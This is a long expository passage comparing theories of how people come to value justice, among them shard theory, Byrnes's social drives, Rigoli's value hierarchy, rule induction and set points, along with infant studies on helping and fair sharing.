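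Shard theory is hard to test directly because a person's shards depend on the details of their past rewards, which nobody has recorded. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the reply was that the theory is best tested through its assumptions. If the brain turned out not to use reinforcement learning, for instance, the argument would fail. But even if all three assumptions are true, people could still come to value justice mainly in the way Millidge describes, so testing the assumptions wouldn't settle the matter.

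### The missing reward for justice

An innate circuit can respond to sugar because the tongue detects it, and perhaps to smiles because they look much the same everywhere, but nothing similar detects justice. Pope and Turner raise this problem with the example of someone who sends a drunken text message and later feels embarrassed. The embarrassment seems to act as a penalty, but evolution can't have supplied a detector for embarrassing texts, because our ancestors had no phones. Pope and Turner say they don't yet understand how the penalty comes about.

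Sotala lists several possible sources of reward, including food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions, and perhaps needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. A reward for justice would most naturally come from moral intuitions. His example of a moral intuition is disgust at incest, which might come from an evolved aversion to sex with one's siblings. No comparable aversion to bribed judges is known. For other intuitions, he draws on theories of how culture shapes them, for example through friends or the customs children grow up with. This leaves open which signal in the brain provides the reward.

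In *Social drives 1* (2025) and a companion piece, Byrnes proposes that people have dozens of innate drives. These are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old regions deep in the brain, that cause reward. He thinks a desire, by contrast, is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. He gives his own desires for world peace and a nap as examples.

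One of the drives Byrnes proposes is a "compassion / spite circuit", which reacts to other people's feelings. Its effect depends on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that someone is thinking about them. When a friend seems happy, the person receives what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, and when the friend suffers, they receive a penalty. If the friend's feelings are about the person, he calls the reward Approval Reward. The circuit also makes it rewarding to see enemies suffer or to provoke them.

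To explain the text message, Byrnes also needs reward to follow from a mere thought. His simpler example is a spider. A large spider nearby is dangerous whether or not you can see it, but the genome can build a detector only for the sight of one. If that detector were the only source of the penalty, you would soon learn to close your eyes to feel better. Byrnes therefore proposes that a learned predictor feeds into the innate circuit. The predictor learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider, and can then trigger a real penalty when you only believe that one is there.

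Under this proposal, the embarrassing text works the same way as the spider behind the sofa. The sender has seen people react badly to him before, and picturing a friend reading the message is similar enough to those occasions to trigger the penalty. A thought about injustice could also trigger a penalty, provided it involves a person whose feelings matter to him.

This would fill the gap in shard theory, but much of it is conjecture. Researchers have identified groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that are active when an animal is hungry and others that are active when it is full, and Byrnes models his friend-or-enemy switch on them. Nobody has found the switch itself. Byrnes calls the relevant neurons hypothesised and points out that many small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus remain unstudied, especially in humans. His agreement with shard theory adds little support, since one of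 the people who developed it says the theory draws an enormous amount from his picture of the brain.

#### Why sympathy is not enough

Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward is a large part of why a general principle, such as preventing suffering, seems right when people reflect on it. Sympathy could make someone care about the victims of an injustice, but it is a poor guide to justice because it favours whoever has our attention. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that sympathy for one person can lead us to help them in ways that harm someone else. For example, a judge who pities the defendant in front of her might be lenient, to the detriment of future victims she never sees.

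Sympathy also gives people a reason to look away. Someone else's suffering is unpleasant, and people can stop feeling bad by helping, by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. Byrnes asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion.

### Wanting to be fair when nobody is watching

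Approval Reward makes people want to live in ways that their friends and idols think well of. Some people's opinions count more than others', so thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of people in their forties. The norms it supports depend on whom a person admires, and can include honesty, ruthlessness or a style of dress. Byrnes, like Millidge, therefore needs culture to supply most of the content of people's values. His theory mainly explains why people care about them.

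A child who wants praise could come to want fairness by imagining approval. When a girl shares her stickers and her father is pleased, she receives Approval Reward. Later, just imagining telling him about it gives her a fainter version of the same reward. She can do this quickly and at any time, so it becomes a habit. Byrnes guesses that some people do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and thinks this is what we call pride.

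The habit also changes how the girl sees herself. Byrnes argues that when people think about themselves, they tend to think about how they look to others. A desire that other people admire therefore seems good when she reflects on having it, and she treats it as part of who she is, while a desire they look down on feels like an urge that gets in the way. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will probably say that he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. Among bookish friends, he would blame his restlessness for keeping him from his reading. He likes the same two activities in both cases, but he would use his willpower to get himself to walk in the first and to read in the second.

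By this stage the girl may want to be fair even when she is sure that nobody will find out. Sharing in secret resembles the many occasions when people did find out, and knowing that she is alone doesn't stop her reaction at once. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, and still feeling anxious despite knowing that the spider can't escape. He expects such reactions to have at least a small effect in the short term, but he also gives reasons to expect people to break norms when they are confident that they won't be caught.

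Suppose, with invented numbers, that her father's actual praise was worth 1 to the girl and imagined approval is worth 0.3. If losing two stickers is worth −0.2 to her, sharing them in secret has a total value of 0.1, and she shares. If losing them is worth −0.5, the total is −0.2, and she keeps them. On this account, people should often be fair in private when they lose little by it, and much less often when they lose a lot.

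In Byrnes's sense, the girl now cares about fairness for its own sake, because the concept itself has come to seem good to her, just as the baby in shard theory wants juice. But he adds that the brain unlearns a desire once it stops predicting reward. Her concern for fairness would then depend on continued approval, real or imagined. If she moved to a place where everyone despised fairness, her concern should gradually weaken.

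Some people hold on to a principle when everyone around them rejects it. Byrnes thinks that people who see themselves as rebels are almost always following norms from somewhere else, perhaps from historical figures or characters in films. This is plausible in many cases, but the theory is difficult to refute because one can nearly always think of someone, living or dead, who might admire what a person is doing. A fair test would need to identify whose admiration the person imagines before seeing how the person behaves.

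#### How punishment gets started

People who care about justice also want others to be just, and they often punish those who aren't. A reader objected that approval could keep this practice of punishment going but can't explain how it began. If people approve of honesty, Approval Reward gives me a reason to be honest. But it gives me a reason to punish a liar only if others will take the punishment as a sign that I value honesty. They will do so only if they already know that people punish violations of norms they care about. The reader added that sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

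Byrnes accepted the challenge and proposed a two-step explanation, which starts with conflicts that don't involve norms. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth's arguing for sushi makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy, getting angry and perhaps retaliating. Everyone sees many conflicts like this and learns that when people are angry at someone, they usually dislike what that person is doing.

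People can then use that knowledge. For example, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol gets angry with her, and Doris infers that Carol cares about honesty. Carol expects this inference, and the expectation brings her Approval Reward, so getting angry at Ella seems like a good idea to her. The same process would work if Doris cared about baggy jeans, which explains why people punish harmless violations.

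The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes had not worked out how the brain moves someone from friend to enemy. The reply also assumes that Doris values honesty. It explains how a norm spreads and how people come to enforce it once someone influential cares about it. If Doris learned to care about honesty from someone she admired, that person's concern for honesty needs explaining too, and approval can't be the explanation at every step.

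### From basic values to ultimate values

To explain why a person adopts one ideal and not another, Rigoli arranges values in a hierarchy. Basic values, at the bottom, are things that feel good or bad from birth, such as food, pain, esteem and contempt. Contextual values come next, and people acquire them because they lead to basic values in particular settings. Ultimate values, at the top, are rules or goals that a person pursues in every setting, such as being fair to others or getting rich.

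In his model the brain chooses an ultimate value by asking which one would best explain a life full of reward:

P(value | reward) ∝ P(value) × P(reward | value)

The first term on the right is how attractive the value seems at the outset, and the second is how likely it is to lead to basic rewards. Rigoli illustrates this with Alexander the Great, who is imagined choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. He gives each option a chance of reward in three settings:

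| Ultimate value | Battlefield | Palace | Public square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to spend equal time in each setting, conquest brings reward with an average probability of 0.73, compared with 0.37 for each of the others. If all three seemed equally attractive initially, the formula gives conquest a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, so he chooses conquest. From then on he pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where a life of luxury would be more rewarding. He is aware of wanting to conquer, but not of the calculation.

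Rigoli also uses the model to explain temptation. When Alexander is surrounded by the sights of the palace, he gives that setting more weight. On these figures, luxury overtakes conquest once the palace has more than about 76 per cent of the weight, if the other two settings share the rest equally. Similarly, an alcoholic who sincerely puts his family first can give in when he passes a bar.

On this theory, honesty is a good general policy that the brain has stopped checking case by case. Rigoli thinks evolution favoured ultimate values because they make choices simpler. Someone who follows the rule "do not lie" loses a little when a lie would have helped her, but she doesn't have to work out the consequences of each possible lie. Unlike the girl in Byrnes's account, she doesn't need to imagine an audience to be honest in private.

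People can also hold values that don't make them happy. In the model, how vigorously someone pursues a value depends on how clearly it beats the alternatives, while their mood depends on how much reward they expect from it. A religious believer who thinks life is for suffering and atonement may pursue that goal with great energy, because every other life seems to lead to hell or contempt, and still be miserable.

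#### Whether a means can become an end for good

The theory depends on Rigoli's claim that the brain turns means into ends. He cites well-established experiments in which animals work for tokens that they associate with food. These experiments show that a neutral object can become desirable in itself, but they don't show that it stays desirable for decades after it has stopped predicting anything good. Working for a token is also very different from dying for a principle, as people sometimes do.

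Byrnes's view that the brain unlearns desires which no longer predict reward suggests the opposite. The two could be reconciled if people rarely recalculate their ultimate values. Rigoli suggests that childhood and adolescence may be special periods for learning them, and that people might become more open to change when they are unsure which value is best. He also expects values to change faster in modern societies, where the ways to gain esteem and comfort keep changing. A concern for justice could then last for many years without reward, though perhaps not indefinitely. He doesn't give a rate, so the theory doesn't yet predict how long a value should last after it stops being useful.

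Words can play a large part in this. People can choose only among values they have thought of, and Rigoli says that communication is probably essential for learning which values are available and what they lead to. For example, a boy could hear from his grandmother that fair people have loyal friends, and adopt fairness before he had received any reward for it. He would have learned about the value through words, but chosen it because he expected a reward. Rigoli acknowledges that the theory has not examined in detail how people learn these beliefs. It also reduces all basic values to a choice between reward and punishment, and assumes that a person has only one ultimate value at a time.

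### Approval without words

If people learn from talk which values are possible, someone must have come to value fairness before people talked much about it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval could have passed on norms before humans had complex language. The paper uses "norm" to mean only a regularity in behaviour, and a grunt or cry would be enough to express disapproval.

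Part of the argument is that learning from disapproval is safer than learning from experience. A scolding upsets a child but can teach them to avoid poisonous mushrooms without the risk of dying from one. Other people's reactions also come at once. An experienced neighbour can show displeasure while a farmer is still planting, whereas a farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique. The other part of the argument is that people who own only what they can carry depend heavily on their reputation, so evolution probably favoured those who responded to approval.

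The same work gives an example of how fairness could have become a norm. It draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who uses evidence of collective hunting to date cooperative ways of life to as early as 1.8 million years ago. The hunters were all present when the group divided the meat, so they could see when someone took too much. Because the others resented this and had weapons, parents had good reason to approve when their children shared fairly. This doesn't require a concept of fairness, since a fair share can be the roughly equal portion that each hunter has come to expect. Other primates also resent getting less than they expected.

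This account addresses the problem that Byrnes's reply left open, because the first disapproval comes from hunters who have lost meat and doesn't depend on an earlier norm. It also gives reward a role in shaping what counts as fair, since children learn which ways of dividing meat bring approval. But it is a "how-possibly" account, which shows that norms could have begun this way and offers no direct evidence that they did. It also explains regular behaviour more easily than concern for fairness, since a hunter who fears a spear may divide the meat evenly whether or not he cares about being fair.

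*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also questions Byrnes and Rigoli's assumption that approval is rewarding from birth. A pleased caregiver tends to bring food, warmth and gentle touch, while an upset one may make loud, unpleasant sounds. Babies can start to learn these connections very early, so they might come to value approval because it is linked to other rewards, and eventually for its own sake.

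If approval is innately rewarding, it should matter to nearly all children, whatever their early care. If babies learn to value it, it should matter less to a child whose caregivers' moods had little to do with how they treated her. She could still learn what people mean by fairness, but praise would do less to make her want it.

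## Views on which neither words nor reward come first

The verbal and reward accounts both assume that children start with no moral principles and must acquire them from experience. Some researchers doubt this. Others accept it but think that reasoning from examples, pursuing goals or dividing up one's options explains much of what the two accounts attribute to talk or reward.

### An innate moral grammar

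The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgement to grammar. Small children produce sentences they have never heard and follow rules that neither they nor their parents could state. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with some of the structure of language, because the speech they hear is too limited to teach it. Mikhail made a similar "poverty of the stimulus" argument about morality in his 2011 book *Elements of Moral Cognition*.

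Moral judgements have a structure that adults rarely explain. The rule "keep your promises" requires a girl to keep her own promises, not to stop other people from breaking theirs. People also distinguish intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, gives the example of making a classmate cry. A pupil might do it deliberately to create a diversion, or the tears might be a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. If parents only say "don't make her cry", it is not obvious how a child learns that the difference matters. Mikhail argues that children don't have to learn it from scratch.

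In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), evolution would have supplied part of f, including features for who acted and what they intended. Experience would still have to fill in local details, such as what counts as property.

The argument depends on the claim that children get too little evidence, which the philosopher Shaun Nichols disputes. It also leaves out motivation, since someone could tell permitted acts from forbidden ones as effortlessly as they tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, without caring about either distinction.

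### Heritable values

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He cited a review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. He put the figure for political values at about 0.4 and listed sensitivity to justice among the heritable moral traits.

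Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A simple estimate doubles the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some measure of fairness and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation is attributed to their shared upbringing.

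Miller says that shared upbringing usually explains little of the difference between people. This is evidence against the view that parents instil values, whether by talk or by praise, but it doesn't rule out lessons that every family teaches, since those don't create differences between families. Twin studies can also overstate the influence of genes. Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, notes that twin models count interactions between genes and shared environment as heritability. For example, a gene might make children more responsive to praise, which would matter only in homes where parents give it. Identical twins share both the gene and the home, so the model would attribute the resulting similarity to genes.

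Alex Turner answered an earlier version of the objection by arguing that a trait can be heritable without being hard-coded. Mathematical ability appears to be heritable, but our ancestors faced little selection pressure for it, so he doubts that genes specify it directly. They might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how neurons initially connect, and he expects similar explanations for heritable biases. In the discussion of Miller's post, *The heritability of human values*, one of shard theory's developers guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory was about how genes influence values rather than how much.

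Miller also pointed out that the heritability of many traits rises with age, while a blank-slate theory seems to predict that it would fall as experience accumulates. Byrnes was not surprised by the rise. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose innate reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never comes across any in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads more widely and meets more people, so she has more chances to find the ideas that suit her.

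These replies show that heritability is compatible with learning from reward. It is also compatible with the verbal account, since genes could affect how readily a child learns from talk. It does not directly support Mikhail's view, because heritability measures differences between people, and a moral grammar that everyone shared would produce no such differences.

Miller also suspects that much of our reward circuitry resists manipulation, because other people would otherwise exploit any chance to rewire what we want. If he is right, values may be harder to change than Millidge's account of propaganda implies. However, such resistance would protect innate rewards better than learned ideals such as justice, which people do sometimes abandon.

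### Inferring rules from examples

Nichols thinks children have plenty of evidence about moral rules and are good at using it. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues offer this as an alternative both to an innate grammar and to theories that trace moral distinctions to emotion. They rely on the size principle, which also appears in research on word learning. When nested hypotheses all fit the evidence, the smallest is the most probable.

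May illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided die. The sequence is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Moral rules can work in the same way. Suppose a boy is trying to work out a rule about other children's toys. A narrow rule forbids four kinds of act, such as breaking a toy or throwing it in a pond. A broad rule forbids those four and also four ways of letting a toy come to harm, such as leaving it out in the rain. He hears three rebukes, all for acts that the narrow rule covers. If each rebuke is equally likely to concern any act that the rule forbids, then:

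P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | broad) = (1/4)³ / (1/8)³ = (8/4)³ = 8

The evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, so if he initially thought the two rules equally likely, he should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. A single rebuke for leaving a toy in the rain would rule it out.

The calculation assumes that the boy's rebukes are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If adults notice a broken toy more readily than a neglected one, they will mostly rebuke him for breakages under either rule, and the odds should be lower than 8 to 1.

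*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people learned unfamiliar rules from examples of violations and then judged new cases. When every example involved someone causing a bad outcome, people extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes, but not to failing to prevent such an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people inferred a narrow rule of this kind from just one example of someone intentionally causing the outcome.

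That is quicker than the size principle alone would imply. In the toy example, a single rebuke favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People seem to expect narrow rules from the outset, as Mikhail would predict. Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn this expectation from the rules they already know, most of which are narrow. If nine in ten familiar rules have been narrow, the odds in favour of a narrow rule start at 9 to 1, and a single rebuke raises them to 18 to 1.

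To test the idea, the researchers taught some participants three rules that forbade only causing an outcome, and others three rules that also forbade allowing it. Those who learned the broader rules were more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three broad rules had more effect than learning one. So experience can change what people expect a new rule to forbid. This doesn't prove that experience created the expectation, since people might also revise an innate bias.

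Nichols's 2021 book on moral learning, *Rational rules*, extends the approach to other parts of morality. People tend to assume that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. Mikhail treats this principle as part of the innate grammar, but Nichols argues that children could infer it from the way adults teach. If adults point out what is forbidden, children can infer that what adults don't mention is allowed.

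People can also learn from whether others agree. A child in Australia may think July is a winter month everywhere, until she hears people in films call it summer and realises that the season depends on where one lives. Nichols thinks people similarly learn that "stealing is wrong" holds universally, while "don't marry your cousin" depends on whose standards one applies.

Nichols's view of where the evidence comes from is close to the verbal account. He argues that parents can simply tell a child the rule, which isn't possible with rats. The child then reasons about what the rule covers, and doesn't just pick up associations between words. May thinks reward also helps, because rules have exceptions that nobody spells out. For example, people learn that white lies rarely lead to punishment, and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

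May's other criticisms are about the limits of the evidence. Many common wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so the theory has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones. The theory also relies heavily on what other people call a violation, which makes it hard to explain how anyone comes to reject a rule they learned. For example, American attitudes towards gay people changed across age groups and religious denominations within a few decades. May suggests that many people changed their minds because a child or friend they already loved came out, and they could not reconcile that love with their disapproval of gay relationships. The size principle does not describe that kind of reasoning.

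Rule induction also has trouble explaining why people care about moral rules. Nichols argues that natural emotions cannot explain moral motivation, and treats people as rule-followers by nature. But people also follow the rules of chess, and most would not mind much if someone changed them, so a tendency to follow rules may not be enough to explain why people care about moral ones.

### Goals as set points

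The reward account has to explain where rewards come from. A program learning to play a video game can receive the game's points directly as rewards. Juechems and Summerfield point out that people receive only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the brain has to work out their worth. They call this the "reward paradox". Innate mechanisms plausibly solve it for hunger and fatigue, but they don't explain why a committed vegetarian puts a low value on a hamburger.

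They propose that reward is progress towards an internal goal. The body already works to keep its temperature and water close to certain levels, or set points. In their theory, people form further set points as they learn, perhaps for financial stability or moral worth. Write θ for a person's current state and θ* for the desired one. The reward for an action is how far it reduces the distance between them:

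R = ‖θ* − θ_before‖ − ‖θ* − θ_after‖

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 4 units short of her set point for food and 1 unit short of her set point for moral worth. Her distance from the goal is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12. Eating her sandwich would make up 1 unit of food and reduce the distance to √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, a reward of 0.96. Giving the sandwich to someone who needs it more would make up the 1 unit of moral worth and reduce the distance to 4, a reward of only 0.12. If she were instead 1 unit short of food and 4 short of moral worth, the two rewards would be reversed, even if the sandwich and her idea of fairness stayed the same.

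Millidge's claim that ideals guide people mainly once their basic needs are met follows from this. Long-term planning is also simpler under this theory. A student can decide to become a lawyer and then choose whatever brings her closer to that, such as studying for her exams, without comparing the total reward of every possible future.

Some evidence supports set points outside basic needs. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who tend to stop work after earning a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. In one experiment, participants ran a virtual zoo and earned money according to whichever they had fewer of, lions or elephants, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. Their choices depended about equally on the animals on offer and on the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance,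 regardless of the total number of animals. But the game paid people to keep the numbers balanced, so the result doesn't show that they would balance hunger against justice similarly. Juechems and Summerfield note that both animals were ultimately worth money.

They also accept that people sometimes do things just because they like them, such as sneaking an extra bite of dessert when full. A larger problem for a value like justice is that a set point can be reached. A person who wants a certain level of moral worth should lose interest in fairness once she has been fair enough, while someone who cares about justice for its own sake still wants the innocent prisoner released. The theory could use a set point for the state of the world instead of for the person's own moral worth. It would then need to explain how she acquired that goal. Saying that people learn their set points leaves open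 whether they learn them through words, reward or something else.

### Values in how people divide up possibilities

Before someone can choose the best option, they need a list of options. Aronowitz argues that this list already contains some of their values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes milk and meat. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?"

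An opponent could say that Masha's question only reflects values she used to have. Aronowitz answers with the example of a robot built to escape from hedge mazes. Its designer fixes the reward, then picks the simplest map that helps the robot earn it. A robot that trims the hedges needs to know their height, while one that only has to get out needs only a floor plan. One could guess each robot's purpose from its map, but the map adds nothing to that purpose, because the designer derived the map from the reward.

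People's mental maps don't come only from their current rewards. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Other divisions, such as indoors and outdoors, are common across cultures. Memory is slow to update, and rebuilding the whole map every time people changed their minds would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions carry information about what people value that their current rewards don't, and that having them is part of what it is to value something.

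On this view, an employer who sincerely believes in fair hiring but only ever asks whether candidates will "fit in" is ambivalent about fairness, whereas on a simple reward theory he values it fully but is bad at thinking about it. Aronowitz thinks he could resolve the conflict by changing either the question he asks or his belief. She also thinks such divisions can improve a person's values. Someone who picks up a bird-loving brother's way of seeing the world thereby gains a reason to care about birds, though she isn't sure this is intuitive.

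The evidence is too weak to support Aronowitz's argument. She knows of no study that looks for people's former values in the way they now divide up their options, and drawing a boundary between indoors and outdoors doesn't obviously express a value. She is also arguing against theories on which values depend only on current reward. Sotala could accept everything she says about Masha and still attribute the distinction between meat and dairy to past rewards, and Millidge could attribute it to the words.

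### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell start from how people talk about their own values. Someone might say, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I tried it and it was pretty dull." This sounds like a mistaken belief, which suggests that people can be wrong about their values and learn more about them. They propose that reward is part of the evidence about what a person values. A pleasant feeling suggests that a person values something, much as wet pavement suggests rain.

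They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate. Someone tells him that they are healthy, and because he already values health, he raises his estimate again without any new reward. Finally, he realizes that people tend to feel disgust at eating insects whatever their values, so his disgust is weaker evidence than he thought. He may still feel it, but he gives it less weight.

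The last step, known as explaining away, distinguishes the proposal from simple reinforcement. Suppose a man feels satisfied after supporting a fairer pay scheme. In this invented example, he feels satisfied if he values fairness, if his colleagues applaud, or both. He initially gives each cause a probability of 0.5, independent of the other. His probability of feeling satisfied is then 0.75, and the feeling raises his estimate that he values fairness to 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67. If he then recalls the applause, the estimate drops back to 0.5, because the applause would have satisfied him anyway. If he knows that nobody applauded, it rises to 1.

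In the update rule described earlier, a reward of a given size raises learned value by the same amount whatever caused it. By contrast, the proposal predicts that people will discount a good feeling once they know it came from something irrelevant. A more sophisticated reward learner might also do this, by attributing the feeling to the applause instead of the pay scheme.

It is hard to say what reward signals are evidence of. One reader objected that "learning about" our values implies that our beliefs are converging on something, and doubted that any such thing exists. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up to their original proposal, calls values "fictional" in the sense that people can have beliefs about Harry Potter and learn more about him, though they see him only on a page or a screen. Similarly, they see their own values only through reward signals.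 But Harry Potter was created by a novelist, and the analogy doesn't explain who or what creates values. A reply to a similar question in the discussion of the original proposal said that nobody yet understands what makes part of such an estimate refer to something real.

### Which questions the views answer

None of these views fully explains the origin, form and force of a value.

| View | Origin | Form | Force |
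|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Innate principles plus local learning | Unspoken rules about acts and intentions | Not explained |
| Rule induction | Inference from examples, mostly supplied by other people | Rules with a definite scope | A general tendency to follow rules |
| Set points | Mostly left open | A desired state on an internal scale | Distance from the goal |
| Divided possibilities | Culture, habit and past values | Boundaries between options and outcomes | Partly, through which options come to mind |
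| Reward as evidence | Left open | Beliefs about what one values | Assumed, not explained |

These views leave different things unexplained, so they can be combined more easily than their authors' disagreements suggest. A girl could infer what fairness requires from a few rebukes and then adopt being fair as a set point. The combined account would still have to explain how the rule became her goal, which is most of the problem and also where the verbal and reward accounts disagree most.

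## Whether people have a value before they have the word

If children learn what justice is from talk, babies who can't yet follow the talk should not expect people to share evenly or prefer those who do. If reward shapes the value, concern about shares could begin as soon as shares affect the child, because getting the smaller portion can feel bad before she knows any words for it. That concern should begin with her own share. If Mikhail is right about an innate moral grammar, some sensitivity to who did what to whom should develop without teaching. A baby could also come to expect even shares just by predicting what people do, without caring whether shares are even.

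Evidence from babies bears mainly on the strict claim that words supply the content, and less on Millidge's broader sense of "linguistic".

### Helping a puppet up a hill

The best-known experiments on babies' morals are about helping, which is a way of treating others well, though not the same as justice. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies of six and ten months a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. One character bumped it up the hill and another bumped it back down. Given a choice between the two, babies of both ages tended to reach for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both drawn to helping and put off by hindering. The researchers suggested that the ability to judge individuals by how they treat others might be a foundation for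 moral thought, and that its early appearance supports the view that it is a biological adaptation.

Critics replied that the babies might simply like whichever character they associated with the climber bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, the climber's gaze towards its goal, and concluded that the babies' preference depended on the gaze. On her reading, babies favour the helper because they can tell what the climber wants.

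Other laboratories have had trouble replicating the basic result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin and showed animated videos to 14- to 16-month-olds. Only 16 of the 32 infants reached for the helper. A sample of that size can easily miss a modest preference. If 60 per cent of infants favoured helpers, about one such study in six would still find 16 or fewer reaching for the helper.

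The next failure is much less likely to be due to bad luck. ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many places, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and could use the data from 567. According to *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce.

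It is hard to say how much of the original claim this refutes. All 37 laboratories used the same version of the hill. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped organise the project, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that they cannot easily tell whether the preference is missing, the method failed to reveal it, or something else, such as the Covid pandemic, interfered.

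*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) has since reported a strong positive result with a different scene. In the study, 24 infants watched a toy bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared on the screen for 30 seconds, the infants looked at the helpful one for an average of 10.06 seconds and at the other for 6.58. Twenty-two of the 24 looked longer at the helper. But the sample was small, Hamlin was one of the researchers, and looking at a rabbit is weaker evidence of liking it than reaching for it.

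Woo and colleagues say that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, still find an overall preference for prosocial characters when they include failed replications. One updated analysis, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, combines 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old. It groups helping, comforting and acting fairly as prosocial, so even a firm overall figure would be weak evidence about fairness in particular. Babies may well have some preference for helpful characters, but the hill experiment no longer provides good evidence that they do.

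### Expecting equal shares

Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) tested fairness more directly in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*. The infants watched films in which one person divided crackers or milk between two others while a black screen hid the amounts. The film then stopped on the outcome. Sometimes each person had two crackers, and sometimes one had three and the other had one. On average, the infants looked at the uneven outcome for 10.57 seconds and at the even one for 8.07 seconds.

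Researchers usually take a longer look to mean that an event broke an expectation, but McMillan and colleagues note that it could also reflect interest, confusion or preference, and that infant tasks rarely distinguish between these. The meta-analysis *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) found that infants respond both to how new a scene looks and to how new its meaning is. A lopsided picture might therefore hold a baby's attention just because it is lopsided. Schmidt and Sommerville checked this by showing the same pictures without the people. Infants then looked at the uneven and even arrangements for about the same time (7.10 and 7.44 seconds), so the people seem to have mattered.

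Other studies support the result, though they disagree about when the expectation begins. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* cites one earlier study that found no such expectation at six or nine months and another that found it at ten. *Developmental Differences in Infants' Fairness Expectations*, which tested 150 infants, places the change between six and twelve months. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019) reduced the task to two cookies and two puppets. In three experiments with 120 nine-month-olds, the infants reacted when one puppet got both cookies. These studies are all much smaller than the ManyBabies project, but together they make it hard to deny that something like fairness exists before a child can talk about it.

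Fifteen-month-olds already understand some words, though probably not "fair". The nine-month-olds are better evidence against the strict verbal account because they understand far fewer words.

Still, an expectation need not be a value. Suppose that a baby has seen people divide food evenly on eight occasions out of ten. A standard measure of surprise depends only on how probable she thought the outcome was:

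surprise = −log₂ P(outcome)

An even split then has a surprise of 0.32 and an uneven one of 2.32. She would stare at the uneven split because it is unexpected, without minding it. In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), evenness would be a feature in f, but the looking test would not measure its weight in w.

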